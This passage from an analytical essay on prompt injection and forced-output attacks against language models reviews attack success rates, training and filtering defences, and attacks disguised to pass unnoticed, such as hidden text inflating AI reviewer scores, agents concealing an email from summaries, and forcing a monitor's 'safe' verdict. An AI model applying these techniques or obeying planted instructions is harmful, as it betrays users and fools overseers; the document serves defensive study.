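| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.5% | 74.6% |

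Size alone gives no protection. In a comparison of three undefended Llama models, the one best at following instructions also had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. An undefended model that follows its user's instructions well will also tend to follow instructions from anyone else whose text reaches it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever began their replies with the fixed word. This is evidence against handwritten forced-output attacks, since an attack that can't force the first word of a reply can't force the whole reply. But the same two models followed more than half of the varied instructions. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because if a model does the user's task and then obeys the planted instruction, the attack counts as a success only in the test with varied instructions. The fixed word is also a standard test, so developers may have trained their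 models to resist it. Chen and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they point out that a closed system may include hidden filters as well as the model.

Their rule that any of six versions counts is also easier to meet than the forced-output requirement, because it lets the attacker choose the wording after seeing the input.

Laboratories' own reports have the same feature. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the rate would reach about 95 percent after only 15 attempts.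 The actual rate was lower even after 200, so some scenarios must resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. One text can't succeed in more scenarios than all the tried texts together, so the rate after 200 attempts is an upper limit for any single text among them, but not for texts that nobody tried.

Newer models resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

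The average model is much less resistant than these. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, a judge model classified 19.6 percent of runs as compromised, with rates from 8.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A run can count as compromised even when the model still does what the user asked. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instruction alongside the requested work, and it completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs. Attacks can also spoil a reply without controlling it. Haiku's success rate on its users' tasks fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent under attack.

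An attack success rate of zero can mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that an undefended Llama-3.1 8B agent never took the attacker's action, but the agent also completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one recorded failure, it wrote out a plan in prose where the application expected a structured command. Jailbreak figures measure forced output even less directly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, confirms a success when at least four of five judge models agree, so many different replies can qualify.

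Reasoning adds a step that the attacker has to get through. If the model first writes some reasoning r, the probability of the target becomes

p(y | x ⊕ S) = sum over r of p(r | x ⊕ S) · p(y | x ⊕ S, r).

The added text must keep the margins positive after any reasoning the model is likely to write, which changes with the user's request. The model may also note in its reasoning that S looks like an attack. So far, the measured protection from reasoning is modest. Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's attacks, which succeeded on Kimi K2 35 percent of the time without reasoning and 30 percent with it. With about 2,400 attacks, that difference is larger than chance would normally produce, but it comes from one model.

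### What each defence changes

Some developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools or documents has no authority. For this to work, the model has to know which text came from where. The application therefore puts outside data in a separate, labelled part of the input, and the software that assembles the input prevents the data from imitating the labels. With u as the user's request and d as the data, the attacker now needs

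f(u, d ⊕ S) = y for all u and d,

where training has taught f not to obey anything in its second argument.

Chen and colleagues do this training with about 19,000 ordinary examples. They insert an unrelated instruction into each example's data, then train the model to prefer its normal answer to the user over an answer to the inserted instruction. An earlier version of the method always put this instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's, and sometimes returned an empty reply. Placing about half of the insertions at the beginning instead raised the defended 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on ordinary agent tasks from 15.5 to 84.5 percent.

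The training also helps the security analyst who wants a model to examine a suspicious text without obeying it. When the user asked for a paraphrase of a sentence that was itself a command, the defended model paraphrased it correctly 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the undefended model.

Optimised attacks do much better against this defence than handwritten ones. Attacks that used the model's weights and a separate suffix for each input raised the share of the defended 70-billion-parameter model's replies that began with the fixed word from 0.5 to 47.1 percent. On the undefended model, the optimised suffixes reached 98.1 percent. These suffixes aren't universal, but the low rates for closed models in the table come from handwritten attacks and may not hold for optimised ones. Putting the developer's question and the untrusted document in separate fields didn't protect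 Jev from fixed texts either. *FlipJev* found that an explicit warning not to trust the document made no difference for five of the nine texts.

Separating the user's instructions from documents doesn't help if the user copies a prompt template from a website, because the attacker's text then arrives in the user's own message, with the user's authority. Huang and colleagues appended their texts to the user's prompt, so training a model only to ignore instructions in documents would not have prepared it to resist them. Chen and colleagues state that they can't protect a system that has to work out for itself which part of its input to follow.

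An input filter restricts the choice of S without changing the model, since the attacker must find a text that both forces the output and passes the filter. Many filters look for unnatural strings, so they are suited to catching the gibberish that a gradient-based search tends to produce, but not an attack written in ordinary sentences. An output filter replaces the reply if it detects something forbidden, so the attacker succeeds only if y itself passes the filter. Some applications allow the model only certain actions, which removes most possible targets whatever the model outputs.

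Random variation changes the input slightly before the model reads it. Meade and colleagues mention a defence of this kind, based on the finding that changing a few characters breaks many attacks. If r is a random alteration, the attacker needs

f(r(x ⊕ S)) = y for most r,

so S must work along with most of its near neighbours. Suppose the defence changes 5 percent of characters at random. A 500-character text then has less than one chance in a hundred billion of arriving intact. Exact copying is especially exposed to this, because the payload gets altered too. A 90-character payload would survive unchanged only about 1 percent of the time, and a faithful copy of a damaged command may not run. The model might repair misspelled words, but it can't repair an account number. The cost falls on users, whose own requests and documents arrive with the same errors.

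Reported success rates for defences deserve some suspicion. *FlipJev* recounts that Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 recent defences, although the reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero.

### How easily a defender can recognise the attack

A forced-output attack is easier to block than most jailbreaks because both the added text and the reply stay the same. Once a developer has seen S, a simple search for that string blocks it. A text that works on everybody is also likely to be found sooner, because the attacker has a reason to use it widely and a single captured copy exposes it.

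If the forced reply is a threat or a link to a fraudulent site, the developer can block the reply too, which also stops every other text that forces it. The developer doesn't need to know the reply in advance, because a program that compares replies can detect when people who asked about French, arithmetic and Peru all receive the same long sentence.

None of this helps if the attacker chooses a reply that the system should often give. Suppose an assistant processes 1,000 insurance claims a day and correctly answers "Approved" to 900 of them. An attacker forces the same answer on 20 claims that it should have rejected. A filter that blocked "Approved" would stop 900 correct approvals to prevent 20 wrong ones, and counting repetitions would reveal almost nothing. To catch the attack, the developer has to check whether each answer is right for its claim, which is the assistant's own job. The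 same applies to a "safe" verdict from a monitor or a valid command to an agent.

Hidden text in a research paper can lead an AI reviewer to score it more favourably, and a slightly generous score doesn't look like an attack. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), hidden texts optimised against Gemini 2.5 Pro raised AI reviewers' scores by 2.26 points on average, and by 1.04 points when GPT-5 was the reviewer.

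The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe required this kind of disguise. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply also passed the concealment check in about 53 percent of those cases, for an overall attack success rate of 8.5 percent. The overall rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5 percent, and it passed the concealment check in only 23.7 percent of the cases where it took the harmful action. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

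These attacks were hard to notice because most of the reply still varied with the user's request. An attacker who wants the same reply to every input can stay hidden only in applications that allow few replies, such as labels, scores or short commands.

### Training compared with filtering

Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that training a model to be safe isn't a sufficient defence on its own. They contrast this training, which adds no delay when the model is in use, with filters that check finished replies and waste the time spent generating any they reject.

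The theorem supports their conclusion less than it seems to. It holds for a network with any weights, including random ones, so it applies equally to carefully and carelessly trained models. Training could in principle prevent any typed text from producing a harmful sentence, and the theorem would still be true because it concerns freely chosen vectors. A defence can be worth having even if it only makes an input very hard to find.

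The experiments are better grounds for the same conclusion. All 13 models in the contest failed at least sometimes, and an attacker with Meta-SecAlign's weights succeeded against it in nearly half of the cases. Chen and colleagues report that a recent image attack succeeded against their defended Qwen3.6 27B model, although handwritten text had never made that model begin its response with the fixed word. Angell and colleagues also argue for separate classifiers, on the grounds that attacks exploit representations that models share, and that developers can inspect and replace a classifier without retraining the model.

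If a filter rejects one fixed target y whenever it sees it, the system never outputs y, whatever anyone types. Training can't guarantee this. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with such a filter, since the filter acts after the network. It also helps if the filter reads only the reply rather than the whole conversation. The reply in a forced-output attack is always y, so the filter gives the same verdict each time, whatever text the attacker adds. If the filter also reads the attacker's text, that text can influence the verdict, as it did when Jev judged records of unsafe behaviour to be safe.

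The guarantee covers only the replies that the filter rejects. It is strongest for replies that no application should ever send, such as threats, but useless for "Approved". Neither a filter on the reply nor a theorem about reachable outputs can show whether the model was right to approve something.
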